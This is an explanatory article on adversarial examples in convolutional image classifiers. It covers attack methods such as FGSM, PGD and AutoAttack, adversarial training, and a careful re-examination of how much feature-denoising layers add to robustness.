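# Layer-level defences against adversarial examples in convolutional networks

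## What is an adversarial example, and how could a layer stop one?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a classifier get it wrong. In image recognition, the alteration is usually too faint for a person to notice. A photograph still plainly shows a car, for example, but the network now puts it in another class. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They searched for the smallest change that would give an image a chosen wrong label, and found a barely visible one for every image they tried. They also compared such changes with random noise on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, with pixel values from 0 to 1. Adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced a small network's accuracy to 0%, while random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly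 readable but left accuracy at 51%.

So the direction of a change matters far more than its size. Researchers have proposed many defences since 2013, including a family that alters the network's layers. Readers need some vocabulary, a little arithmetic and a fair amount of knowledge about how attackers work to judge those defences.

The perturbation budget, written ε, is the largest change that the attacker may make. Most studies apply it to each pixel value separately (the ℓ∞ norm), while some limit the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation (the ℓ2 norm). Image files store colour values as whole numbers from 0 to 255, but many papers rescale them to run from 0 to 1, so a budget of 8 becomes 8/255, or about 0.031. That is the usual budget for CIFAR-10, a set of 32×32 colour photographs in ten classes. MNIST studies often allow 0.3 on the 0-to-1 scale, almost ten times as much, because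 the digits are nearly pure black and white. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) points out that an attacker with a budget above 0.5 can turn any image into a uniform grey, which sets an upper limit on useful budgets.

Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified images that a network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget. It is only ever an upper limit, since a better attack can lower it. Some papers give a fooling rate instead, the share of images whose predicted label changes. For $m$ images $x_i$, a perturbation $v$ and a classifier $\hat{k}$, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, computed it as

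$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\mathbf{1}\left[\hat{k}(x_i+v)\neq\hat{k}(x_i)\right].$$

The formula doesn't use the true label, so the fooling rate need not equal 100% minus the robust accuracy. Suppose a network labels 90 of 100 images correctly and an attack changes 60 of its labels. Of those 60, 55 go from right to wrong and five go from one wrong label to another. Clean accuracy is 90%, the fooling rate is 60% and robust accuracy is 35%.

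### What the network computes

A convolutional network turns an image into class scores through a stack of layers. In a convolution, a small grid of weights slides across the image. At each position, the layer multiplies the weights by the values beneath them and adds up the products. These sums form a feature map, and one layer typically produces dozens or hundreds of feature maps, each from its own weights. An activation function is then applied to each sum separately. The most common one, ReLU, replaces negative values with zero and leaves positive values unchanged. Many networks also have skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output, so a signal can bypass the layer as well as pass through it. The last layer gives one score per class, and the label is the class with the highest score.

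During training, a loss function measures how badly the scores fit the correct label. Backpropagation works backwards through the layers to find the gradient of the loss, which is how much the loss would change if each weight moved a little. Training then shifts the weights so that the loss falls. The same calculation also gives a gradient for each pixel, which an attacker can use to shift the pixels so that the loss rises while the weights stay fixed.

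### Why many small changes add up

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) showed the effect with a single weighted sum $w^\top x$ over $n$ inputs. A perturbation $\eta$ changes the sum by $w^\top\eta$. If no entry of $\eta$ may exceed $\varepsilon$ in magnitude, the attacker's best choice is $\eta=\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w)$, which raises inputs with positive weights and lowers those with negative weights. These changes all increase the sum, by a total of $\varepsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average magnitude of the weights.

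A 32×32 colour image has 3,072 values. If every weight has size 0.01 and ε = 8/255, the chosen perturbation moves the sum by 3,072 × 0.01 × 0.0314, or about 0.96. If the sign of each change is random instead, most of the terms cancel, and the typical shift is √3,072 × 0.01 × 0.0314, or about 0.017. This is 55 times smaller, even though each pixel changes by the same amount. If the sum separates two classes and an image lies half a unit from the threshold, the chosen perturbation flips the label, while the random one almost never will. The ratio between the two shifts is the square root of the number of inputs, so the gap is wider for larger images.

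Measurements on real networks show the same pattern. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues looked for a single perturbation that they could add to every image. Theirs fooled CaffeNet, an early convolutional network, on 85% of images from ImageNet (a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes). On the 0-to-255 scale, the perturbation had a length of 2,000, compared with about 50,000 for the average image. Random perturbations of the same length fooled the network on 10% of images.

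In its strict form, the linear explanation treats a deep network as one long sum. A ReLU network consists of flat pieces, so the strict form requires an image and its adversarial counterpart to lie on the same piece. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reported that they lie on different pieces, and that a network bends more along the attack direction than along a random direction. These findings rule out the strict form but not a weaker one, in which the gradient at the original image only has to remain a usable guide for a short distance.

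Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, proved something close to this for convolutional networks with random, untrained weights and two classes, where the sign of the output decides the label. They showed that the output is probably no larger than some constant $a$, that the gradient at the image probably has length at least $C$, and that the gradient probably changes by no more than $C/3$ within a distance of $2a/C$. Following the gradient downhill for that distance therefore lowers a positive output by at least $(2a/C)\times(2C/3)=4a/3$, which is more than $a$, so the sign flips. A negative output flips the same way, uphill. A more technical version of the proof shows that a single gradient step is enough. The distance is of the order of the image's length divided by $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of inputs. For 3,072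 inputs, that is about 1/55 of the image's length, up to a constant that depends on the architecture. The theorem assumes a fixed number of layers and a smooth activation, which excludes ReLU, and it does not cover trained weights. Even so, it suggests that the weakness exists before training starts, which is one reason to look at the layers.

### Computing the perturbation

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) applies the rule from the weighted sum to a whole network, with the loss gradient in place of the weights. For an image $x$ with correct label $y$, network weights $\theta$ and loss $L$, Goodfellow and colleagues set

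$$x' = x+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\right).$$

The fast gradient sign method needs one forward and one backward pass to make an adversarial example. It changes each pixel by up to ε, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1. In "Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples", a maxout network trained on MNIST misclassified 89.4% of the examples made this way with ε = 0.25.

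Because the network bends, a single long step can overshoot or head off in a poor direction. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many short steps and recomputes the gradient at each one:

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi\left(x^{t}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^{t},y)\right)\right).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi$ is a projection, which for a per-pixel budget clips every value to within ε of the original. Although PGD stands for projected gradient descent, the attack increases the loss. Mądry and colleagues started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. From this they conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. Later work qualified the conjecture, since PGD's results depend on its step size and the loss it is set to maximize, but PGD is still the basic white-box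 test.

### What the attacker knows

A white-box attacker knows the architecture and the weights, and can compute the loss gradient exactly. FGSM and PGD are white-box attacks. For defences that draw random numbers, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) assume in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that the attacker knows the distribution of those numbers but not the values drawn.

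A black-box attacker does not have the network's weights, and *Beware the Black-Box* (Mahmood, van Dijk and Gurevin, 2020) classifies such attackers by the information they use instead. Two kinds of attack are query attacks, in which the attacker submits images and observes the network's output. In a score-based attack, the attacker sees the probability for every class. Small changes in those probabilities show which alterations help, and the attacker can use them to estimate the gradient or just keep the alterations that work. In a decision-based attack, the attacker sees only the final label and searches for the boundary between two classes, for example by repeatedly halving the interval between an image on one side and an image on the other.

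A transfer attack may need no queries. The attacker trains a substitute network, runs a white-box attack on it and submits the resulting images to the target. An attacker with query access can make the substitute copy the target more closely by labelling its training images with the target's predictions.

Transfer attacks work because different networks share many adversarial examples, though how many varies widely. Szegedy and colleagues trained two small fully connected networks on separate halves of MNIST. Perturbations that always fooled the first network fooled the second only 5.9% of the time at their minimal size, but 43% of the time when enlarged to a standard deviation of 0.1. Noise of that strength fooled it 2.7% of the time. In ImageNet experiments by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, with a budget of 10 on the 0-to-255 scale, a perturbation computed on VGG-19 fooled five other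 architectures on 53% to 74% of images, while one computed on GoogLeNet fooled other architectures on 39% to 46%. A defence may therefore withstand a transfer attack only because the perturbations were computed on a poor substitute network.

### Attacking a defended network

Some defences make gradients useless to an attacker without removing the adversarial examples. This is called gradient masking, or obfuscated gradients. An attacker can still find the examples by using a substitute for the gradient or a method that doesn't need one. Because of gradient masking, white-box attacks, in which the attacker has the network's weights, are not always a harder test than attacks without the weights, even though an attacker with the weights can do everything that one without them can.

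Athalye and colleagues introduced such a substitute, backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), for layers that have no usable derivative, such as a layer $f^i$ that rounds its input or jumps between values. The attacker picks a smooth function $g$ with $g(x)\approx f^i(x)$, runs the image forward through the real network, and replaces $f^i$ with $g$ only in the backward pass, which computes the gradient. If the layer cleans its input and returns something close to it, $g$ can often be the identity function, which treats the layer as if it did nothing. The resulting gradient is slightly wrong, so the attack tends to need more steps. The forward pass still has to use the real layer. When Athalye and colleagues used the approximation in both passes, the attack became much weaker or failed.

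Randomness calls for a different remedy. If a layer adds fresh noise or drops random units on each run, a gradient from one run reflects that run's luck. Expectation over transformation (EOT) averages over many. With $r_1,\dots,r_n$ as independent draws of the defence's randomness,

$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}_r\left[f_r(x)\right]\approx\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\nabla_x f_{r_i}(x).$$

The average gradient points towards changes that mislead the network on most draws of the noise, and the attacker uses it in PGD as usual. The attacker must run the network $n$ times per step, while the defender runs it only once per image, so the noise does increase the computation needed for an attack.

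These tools are hard to apply well, and many designers of defences failed to do so when testing their own work. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, therefore fixed a standard set of four attacks, AutoAttack, that needs no tuning. Two are versions of PGD that set the step size automatically, halving it when progress stalls and returning to the best image so far. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. The fourth, Square Attack, is a score-based query attack that makes random changes and uses no gradient. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. For random defences, the PGD versions average 20 gradients per step, as in EOT.

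The two versions of PGD differ in the loss that they climb. One uses cross-entropy, the standard training loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct class. When a network is extremely confident, that probability rounds to 1 and the gradient rounds to zero. The other uses a ratio of score differences,

$$-\frac{z_y-\max_{i\neq y}z_i}{z_{\pi_1}-z_{\pi_3}},$$

where $z_y$ is the score of the correct class and $z_{\pi_1}$ and $z_{\pi_3}$ are the highest and third-highest scores. (AutoAttack itself runs a variant that aims at nine wrong classes in turn.) Multiplying every score by 1,000 leaves the ratio as it was, so mere confidence cannot flatten it. On a CIFAR-10 network that Atzmon and colleagues had published in 2019, the cross-entropy version left 79.67% robust accuracy at ε = 0.031 (on the 0-to-1 scale), barely below the clean accuracy of 81.30%. AutoAttack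 as a whole left 40.22%.

Under AutoAttack, 48 of 49 published models without random parts had lower robust accuracy than their original papers had reported, and for 13 of them the difference exceeded ten percentage points. AutoAttack soon became the common test for comparing defences. According to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022), RobustBench, a public leaderboard of more than 120 defence models, reports each model's accuracy under AutoAttack.

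Croce and Hein offered AutoAttack as a minimum test, and a fixed test cannot anticipate every design. An adaptive attack is built against a particular defence, after reading how it works and guessing where it will fail. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) substantially reduced the accuracy of all thirteen defences they attacked. The defences came from leading conferences, and the designers of nearly all of them had run adaptive tests of their own. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues used only well-known techniques, and they argued that the work cannot be automated, because no single attack would have beaten all thirteen. A good AutoAttack score is thus weaker evidence for an unusual layer than for a standard network.

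### Adversarial training

Adversarial training, the defence that has best withstood attack, changes the training data rather than the layers. The training procedure keeps generating adversarial examples against the network's current weights, and the network learns from them. When Goodfellow and colleagues did this with FGSM, their network's error on FGSM examples from MNIST fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on random noise of the same size had almost no effect, with errors of 86.2% and 90.4% in two variants. This is expected, because random changes mostly cancel in the weighted sum and so give the network little to learn from.

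Their test used the same attack as their training, which flatters the result. Mądry and colleagues later found that at large budgets a network can overfit to FGSM's narrow range of examples and show no resistance to PGD. They put the stronger attack inside the training loop and stated the goal as

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\right].$$

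The inner maximum is the attack, which PGD approximates, and the outer minimum is ordinary training on whatever images the attack returns.

Their 2017 results on CIFAR-10, with a perturbation budget of 8 on the 0-to-255 scale, are still a reference point. The network kept 45.8% robust accuracy against 20-step white-box PGD. Against transfer attacks using 7-step PGD, it kept 64.2% when the substitute was an independent copy with the same adversarial training, and 86.0% when the substitute had been trained only on clean images. Measured robustness therefore depends heavily on the attack. Croce and Hein later ran AutoAttack on the model and measured 44.04%, so the original white-box figure was close to accurate.

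Adversarial training with seven PGD steps per image adds seven forward and backward passes, so it takes roughly eight times as much computation as ordinary training. It reduced accuracy on clean images from 95.2% to 87.3%, and small networks ended up predicting the same class for every image. The protection is also specific to the perturbation limit used in training. As Athalye and colleagues noted, training on examples with a per-pixel limit gives only limited resistance to perturbations that obey some other limit. These drawbacks are why a layer that resists adversarial examples by design, or at least makes adversarial training more effective, is appealing.

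### What a changed layer could do

One option is to remove the perturbation, for example by averaging neighbouring values in a feature map, so that changes of opposite sign cancel while broad shapes survive. In the weighted-sum example, removing nine tenths of the perturbation would cut the shift from 0.96 to about 0.1. But this holds only for a perturbation designed without accounting for the layer. A white-box attacker computes the gradient through the averaging too, and PGD then tends to find smooth perturbations that averaging leaves in place. The layer helps to the extent that these perturbations do less damage than the ones it removes. Any skip connection around the layer is a further problem because it carries the unaveraged feature map forward.

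Another option is to limit how much a perturbation grows as it passes through the network. ReLU never enlarges the difference between two inputs, so the growth comes from the weights. Szegedy and colleagues showed that multiplying the upper bounds on growth in each layer gives an upper bound for the whole network. Shrinking the weights is not enough, however. Halving every weight in the example cuts the shift to 0.48 but also halves the distance between the image and the threshold, so the attack works just as well. The network has to magnify small changes less while still keeping its classes well apart.

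A layer can also hide the gradient. If it rounds the weighted sum to the nearest 0.1, the derivative between jumps is zero, so FGSM gets no sign from it and PGD stays at its starting point, which makes the measured robust accuracy look excellent. Yet the perturbation $\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w)$ still moves the sum by about 0.96, rounding aside. An attacker using BPDA treats the rounding as the identity and immediately recovers the weights' signs. A transfer attacker can get approximate signs from another network, and a query attacker can alter patches of the image and check when the output changes. Unlike removing perturbations or limiting their growth, hiding the gradient cannot make a network more robust, because every adversarial example is still within the budget.

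A saturating activation, which levels off for large inputs, both limits how far a perturbation can push the output and drives the gradient towards zero. Either effect could produce a high score against PGD, and telling them apart requires attacks that work around the gradient or do not use it.

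## How does a feature-denoising layer work, and how much does it add?

A feature-denoising layer replaces each position in a feature map with an average over positions that resemble it, which can cancel part of the perturbation. *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2018) added such layers to large ImageNet classifiers and trained the networks on adversarial examples. One of these networks reached 55.7% robust accuracy in a test where the best earlier result was 27.9%, and an entry based on the method won a competition that year. The same network without the layers reached 52.5%, so the layers added only 3.2 percentage points.

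### Noise in the feature maps

The idea for feature denoising came from looking at feature maps. Xie and colleagues compared how a middle layer of a ResNet-50, a 50-layer network with skip connections, responded to an image and to its adversarial version. The perturbation budget was 16 on a scale of 256, or about 0.06 on the 0-to-1 scale. In one example, the attack made the network classify a digital clock as a space heater. The strong activations lay mostly on meaningful parts of the clean photograph, but in the adversarial version they also appeared across irrelevant regions.

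The attack budget limits the change to each pixel but not the change to the features, and the perturbation grows from layer to layer. *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser* (2017), which presented a pixel denoiser, called this growth the error amplification effect. A filter applied to the image leaves some of the perturbation, which the layers then magnify. Filters between the layers can reduce it again after it has grown.

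The evidence for noisy features is mostly visual. Xie and colleagues found the noise hard to measure because adding a block and retraining the network tends to change the size and distribution of all its features. Much of the noise disappears between their pictures of feature maps before and after filtering, but the "after" pictures show the output of the filter alone, before a skip connection adds the unfiltered features back.

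### The non-local mean

The non-local mean, a filter borrowed from photo restoration, worked best. It averages each point with similar points anywhere in the image, so one patch of sky can help to clean another on the far side of a tree. An ordinary blur smears edges because it averages each point with its neighbours.

In a network, the values of all the channels at position $i$ form a vector $x_i$. The filter replaces it with

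$$y_i=\frac{1}{\mathcal{C}(x)}\sum_{j\in\mathcal{L}}f(x_i,x_j)\,x_j,$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the set of all positions, $f$ gives a larger weight to positions that resemble $i$, and $\mathcal{C}$ scales the result. Xie and colleagues tried two choices of $f$.

The Gaussian form uses

$$f(x_i,x_j)=e^{\theta(x_i)^\top\phi(x_j)/\sqrt{d}},\qquad \mathcal{C}(x)=\sum_{j\in\mathcal{L}}f(x_i,x_j),$$

where $d$ is the number of channels, and $\theta$ and $\phi$ are linear maps that the network learns. Dividing by the sum makes the weights add up to 1. Transformers, the networks behind most language models, compute the weights of their self-attention layers in the same way. Self-attention then averages a further learned transformation of each vector, whereas the denoising filter averages the vectors $x_j$ themselves. Each output channel therefore still corresponds to the same input channel.

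The simpler dot-product form sets $f(x_i,x_j)=x_i^\top x_j$ and divides by the number of positions, $N$. It has no weights to learn, and its coefficients need not add up to 1, so strictly speaking it isn't an average.

Both forms compare every position with every other, which takes a lot of computation early in the network, where feature maps are large. With the usual 224×224 input, the first feature map that Xie and colleagues filtered has 56×56 positions, which makes nearly ten million pairs. The last has 7×7 positions and 2,401 pairs.

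### A worked example

A feature map might have four positions and two channels, the first responding to wheels and the second to sky. Position A lies on a wheel, with features (1, 0). B and C lie on sky, with features (0, 1). D is also sky, but an attacker has raised its wheel channel from 0 to 0.5, so its features are (0.5, 1). We assume the learned maps make the weights equal to $e^{2x_i\cdot x_j}$.

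For D, the dot products with A, B, C and D itself are 0.5, 1, 1 and 1.25, which give weights of 2.72, 7.39, 7.39 and 12.18. The new value of D's wheel channel is

$$\frac{2.72\times1+7.39\times0+7.39\times0+12.18\times0.5}{2.72+7.39+7.39+12.18}\approx0.30.$$

The false activation falls from 0.5 to 0.30, mainly because B and C resemble D and have no wheel activation. But the filter also changes A, whose weights are 7.39, 1, 1 and 2.72:

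$$\frac{7.39\times1+1\times0+1\times0+2.72\times0.5}{7.39+1+1+2.72}\approx0.72.$$

The true activation falls from 1 to 0.72 because no other position looks much like A. The filter therefore removes part of the signal from a small or rare object, which is why a skip connection carries the unfiltered features around the filter.

The filter also spreads the false activation. B and C had no wheel activation before, but now each has about 0.20, most of it from D. This spreading does less harm if the next layers respond to strong local peaks than if they add up the whole map.

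The attacker could also perturb all the sky positions alike. If B, C and D all have features (0.5, 1), the filter moves D's wheel channel from 0.5 to about 0.53, so it removes none of the perturbation. Averaging over similar positions cancels only the changes that those positions do not share, so the network containing the filter must have learned to cope with shared changes.

The dot-product form, by contrast, gives wheel activations of 0.31 at A and 0.28 at D on the original four positions, so the true and false activations are almost equal. Its weights rise less sharply with similarity than the exponential weights do, and it gives larger outputs to positions that resemble many others. Yet in the white-box tests on ImageNet it did only marginally worse than the Gaussian form, so the filter's effect on a single activation is a poor guide to a trained network's accuracy.

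### Simpler filters, and the block around them

Xie and colleagues also tested three local filters, each covering a 3×3 patch. The bilateral filter uses the same similarity weights as the non-local mean but only within the patch. The mean filter gives all nine positions equal weight. The median filter takes the middle of the nine values, separately for each channel. If eight values are 0 and the ninth is a false activation of 0.9, the mean filter leaves 0.1 at the centre and the median filter leaves 0. The median filter would also delete a real detail that occupied only one position.

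Every filter sits inside the same block. After the filter, a 1×1 convolution mixes the channels at each position, using learned weights and no neighbouring positions. The block then adds the result to its own input:

$$z_i=x_i+Wy_i,$$

where $W$ stands for the weights of the 1×1 convolution. By adjusting $W$ during training, the network sets how much filtered signal to combine with the original. In the worked example, if $W$ passes the filtered values through unchanged, the wheel channel becomes 1.72 at A and 0.80 at D. The true activation is then about 2.2 times the false one, compared with 2 times before the block and 2.4 times after the filter alone. The skip connection thus protects the signal at the price of letting much of the noise through.

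The residual connection also lets an attacker's gradient pass through the block. The derivative of the block's output with respect to its input is $I+W\,\partial y/\partial x$, and the identity term $I$ remains even if the filter's own derivative is close to zero. A white-box attacker can therefore backpropagate through the block without a substitute such as BPDA. The design does not hide the gradient, unlike some earlier defences that cleaned the pixels with non-differentiable operations.

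By default, the networks had four denoising blocks, one at the end of each of the four main stages of a ResNet.

### Results against white-box attacks

Xie and colleagues trained every network in the comparison, with or without denoising blocks, on adversarial examples. For each batch, they ran 30 steps of PGD with a maximum perturbation of 16 per pixel (on a scale of 256) and updated the weights using only the perturbed images. This takes about 30 times as much computation as ordinary training. Training a ResNet-152 without the blocks took about 52 hours on 128 graphics processors.

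They then attacked the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, again with PGD and a budget of 16. For each image, the attack picked a wrong class at random and tried to push the network towards it. An image counted as correct if the network still gave the true label, whether or not the attack reached its chosen class. The version of the paper published at the CVPR conference in 2019 gives the accuracies that Xie and colleagues plotted:

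| Network (all adversarially trained) | 10 PGD steps | 100 PGD steps | 2,000 PGD steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 49.7% | 38.7% | 35.8% |
| ResNet-152 | 52.5% | 41.7% | 39.2% |
| ResNet-152 with four Gaussian non-local blocks | 55.7% | 45.5% | 42.6% |

The denoising blocks added 3.2 percentage points of accuracy at 10 attack steps and 3.4 at 2,000, and between 3.2 and 4.1 at every setting from 10 to 100 steps. Longer attacks did not close the gap, as they should have if the blocks merely slowed the attack down. Accuracy also changed little between 1,000 and 2,000 steps, so more steps of the same attack would probably not have changed the result.

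With 50,000 test images, the sampling error of each accuracy is only about 0.2 points, so a three-point difference is well outside it. Sampling error does not include variation between training runs. Xie and colleagues repeated the non-adversarial training of ResNet-152 twice and got clean accuracies within 0.05 points of the first run. They reported no repeats of the adversarial training, which is less stable and takes much more computation.

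Adding four denoising blocks helped about as much as adding 51 layers. Going from ResNet-101 to ResNet-152 added 2.8 points at 10 steps and 3.4 at 2,000. The gain from denoising is good for four small blocks, but it is an ordinary improvement in a network that adversarial training had already made robust.

### What else could explain the gain?

A denoising block adds parameters as well as a filter, and extra parameters can help by themselves. To separate the two effects, Xie and colleagues built a "null" block that kept the 1×1 convolution and the skip connection but left out the filter. It added the same number of parameters as the mean, median and dot-product blocks but did worse than all of them against white-box attacks. They also tried adding four standard residual blocks, making a 164-layer network. This helped, but less than any type of denoising block, so the denoising blocks' benefit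 doesn't come from added capacity alone.

The denoising block also depends on its 1×1 convolution and skip connection. Without the convolution, accuracy fell from 55.7% to 52.1% at 10 steps and from 45.5% to 36.8% at 100, where the network with no blocks scored 41.7%. A badly integrated filter can therefore be worse than no filter, presumably because it removes useful signal as well as noise. Without the skip connection, training failed and the loss never came down.

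The blocks also raised the adversarially trained network's accuracy on unmodified images, where there was no perturbation to remove. Adversarial training had reduced the plain ResNet-152's accuracy on these images from 78.91% to 62.32%. With the blocks, the adversarially trained network reached 65.30%. This gain of 3.0 points was almost as large as the gain under a 10-step attack.

Dividing robust accuracy by clean accuracy shows roughly what share of its correct answers each network kept under attack. The share was 84.2% without the blocks and 85.3% with them against a 10-step attack, and 62.9% and 65.2% against a 2,000-step attack. On this measure, the blocks made the network only slightly more resistant, and much of their benefit came from improving the classifier overall. They may do this by making adversarial training work better, since a network that trains only on perturbed images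 has to learn its classes from noisy features. Clean accuracies for the adversarially trained null-block network would help test this explanation, but Xie and colleagues did not report them.

In networks with ordinary training, the blocks barely changed clean accuracy. All the ResNet-152 variants stayed within about 0.2 points of the baseline. Xie and colleagues took this to suggest that the blocks are specifically useful against adversarial noise, which ordinary training doesn't involve. The result would also fit if the blocks helped with any sufficiently noisy training data.

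*Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness* does not report any attack on a network that had denoising blocks but only ordinary training. The paper ends with a hope for architectures with "innate" robustness, which that experiment would have tested directly. There is reason to doubt that such a network would resist attack, because its skip connections would carry the perturbation past each filter and its other layers would not have been trained to resist perturbations that survive averaging. The evidence supports adding denoising blocks to adversarial training but provides no support for using them alone.

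### Why 27.9% is a poor baseline

The denoising blocks account for 3.2 points of the 27.8-point increase from 27.9% to 55.7%, or about an eighth. The other 24.6 points are the difference between the earlier best system and Xie and colleagues' network without the blocks. Adversarial training probably explains much of that difference, but this comparison can't isolate its effect because the two systems also differed in architecture and implementation.

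The earlier result came from adversarial logit pairing on Inception-v3. Logit pairing is a form of adversarial training that adds a penalty when the network gives different class scores to an image and its adversarial counterpart. Its robustness was already in dispute when Xie and colleagues wrote, after *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018) critically re-examined it. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (2019) later listed it among the many defences that attackers had bypassed. A stronger attack would thus have left the earlier system below 27.9%, which would make the total improvement larger but would not increase the blocks' share of it.

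Facebook AI blurred the distinction in its summary for a general audience, *New feature-level denoising model improves adversarial robustness*, by putting 55.7% next to 27.9% and leaving out the 52.5% in between. It did say that a large-scale system for adversarial training was important to the success. It also released that system and the trained models, which made independent tests possible.

### Black-box attacks and the 2018 competition

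The method's most visible success was in the Competition on Adversarial Attacks and Defenses (CAAD) 2018. Each defence faced 48 attacks submitted to the same contest, on a secret set of images similar to ImageNet. The attacks could change each pixel value by up to 32 on a 256-level scale, twice the limit Xie and colleagues used in training. A defence got credit for an image only if it classified all 48 adversarial versions correctly.

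The winning entry used a ResNeXt-101, a relative of ResNet, with a non-local denoising block after every residual block. It scored 50.6%, compared with 40.8% for the runner-up and 8.6%, 3.6% and 0.6% for the next three entries.

The ten-point lead doesn't measure what the blocks added, since the two leading entries may have differed in many other ways and Xie and colleagues gave no score for their entry without blocks. A controlled test comes closer. They took the five best attacks from the 2017 contest and applied the same scoring rule and budget to the ImageNet validation images:

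| Defence | Accuracy against all five attacks |
|---|---|
| ResNet-152, adversarially trained, no blocks | 43.1% |
| With four null blocks (no filter) | 44.1% |
| With four dot-product non-local blocks | 46.2% |
| With four Gaussian non-local blocks | 46.4% |
| With a Gaussian non-local block after every residual block | 49.5% |

Adversarial training mattered most here too. The adversarially trained network scored 43.1% without denoising blocks, while the 2017 winner, a pixel denoiser, scored 0.04%. Adding four non-local blocks raised the result by 3.3 points. Adding one after each of the 50 residual blocks raised it by 6.4 points, the largest gain in the paper. To make 50 non-local blocks computationally feasible, Xie and colleagues compared each position with a version of the feature map reduced to a quarter of its original size.

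The local filters scored between 43.6% and 44.4%, which is no clear improvement over the null block. They had outperformed it in the white-box test, so their benefit depends on the attack. The non-local filters outperformed the null block in both tests, so the evidence for them is stronger.

The competition entry ranked first against 48 unseen black-box attacks, but it was no more robust to white-box attacks than a plain ResNet-152 without denoising. Under white-box PGD with a budget of 16, its accuracy fell from 56.0% at 10 steps to 40.4% at 100, slightly below the ResNet-152's 41.7%, despite its many denoising blocks. The two networks also differed in architecture and training settings, so the blocks may not be the cause.

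### What happens when any wrong answer will do?

All the white-box results above come from attacks aimed at one randomly chosen class. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) defines an attack as targeted if the attacker wants a specific misprediction, and untargeted if any misprediction will do. The difference is large on ImageNet, where more than a hundred of the classes are dog breeds.

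Randomly targeted attacks give a generous estimate of robust accuracy because they aren't designed to find the easiest error. Suppose a network gives a photograph of a terrier a score of 10 for the correct breed, 9 for a similar breed and 2 for "space heater". An untargeted attack has to close a gap of 1, while an attack targeting "space heater" has to close a gap of 8. The targeted attack may push the image into some other wrong class along the way, which still counts as an error. Xie and colleagues followed common practice in using random targets, and one can argue that confusing two similar breeds matters less than mistaking a terrier for a heater.

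Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, ran the untargeted test. They proposed a training method of their own and used adversarially trained ResNet-152s, with and without denoising blocks, as competitors. For a budget of 16 on the 0-to-255 scale, they took the published models. For a budget of 4, they trained their own versions. The untargeted attack maximized the difference between the highest wrong score and the correct score, which Qin and colleagues had found more effective than maximizing the cross-entropy loss. They tested the first 1,000 images of the test set:

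| Budget and network | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under untargeted attack | Images pushed into a random target class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16, without blocks | 64.1% | 6.3% | 40.0% |
| 16, with blocks | 66.8% | 7.5% | 38.0% |
| 4, without blocks | 69.2% | 39.7% | 0.5% |
| 4, with blocks | 69.7% | 38.9% | 0.4% |

At the larger budget, the published denoising model kept 7.5% accuracy, whereas Xie and colleagues had measured 42.6% for their best ResNet-152 under 2,000 steps of the targeted attack. The images and attack details differ, but the obvious reason for a gap this large is that Xie and colleagues used a targeted attack. The same difference appears within a single study at the smaller budget, where the targeted attack almost never produced its target class, while the untargeted attack reduced accuracy by about 30 points.

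The blocks' advantage also almost disappears. They are 1.2 points ahead at a budget of 16 and 0.8 points behind at a budget of 4, or 12 and 8 images out of 1,000. Chance could easily produce either difference. The test is too small to rule out a benefit of a point or two, and Qin and colleagues' retrained networks may not have been the best versions of the design. However, the results at a budget of 4 don't support a gain as large as the original three points.

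Qin and colleagues questioned the larger budget, 16/255, because the perturbed images seemed to show parts of objects from other classes laid over the original. An attack that visibly alters the content no longer fits the usual definition of an adversarial example, so low accuracy against it is weaker evidence that a defence has failed. Their own method, which changes the training loss, did no better at that budget, with 6.1% accuracy. At 4/255 it kept 47.0%, about eight points more than the network with denoising blocks.

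In another independent test, *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2019), the published feature-denoising model was the most robust of eight ImageNet models under untargeted white-box attacks on 1,000 randomly chosen images. The test does not show how much the denoising blocks added, because the other seven models did not include the same ResNet-152 with the same adversarial training and no blocks. Dong and colleagues interpret the result as evidence that PGD-based adversarial training works on ImageNet.

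They also found that the ranking of two defences can reverse when the budget or the number of steps changes, and they advised researchers to plot accuracy over a range of budgets. Xie and colleagues varied the number of steps widely but kept the white-box budget at 16. Their three-point gain was therefore measured at only one budget and against one kind of attack.

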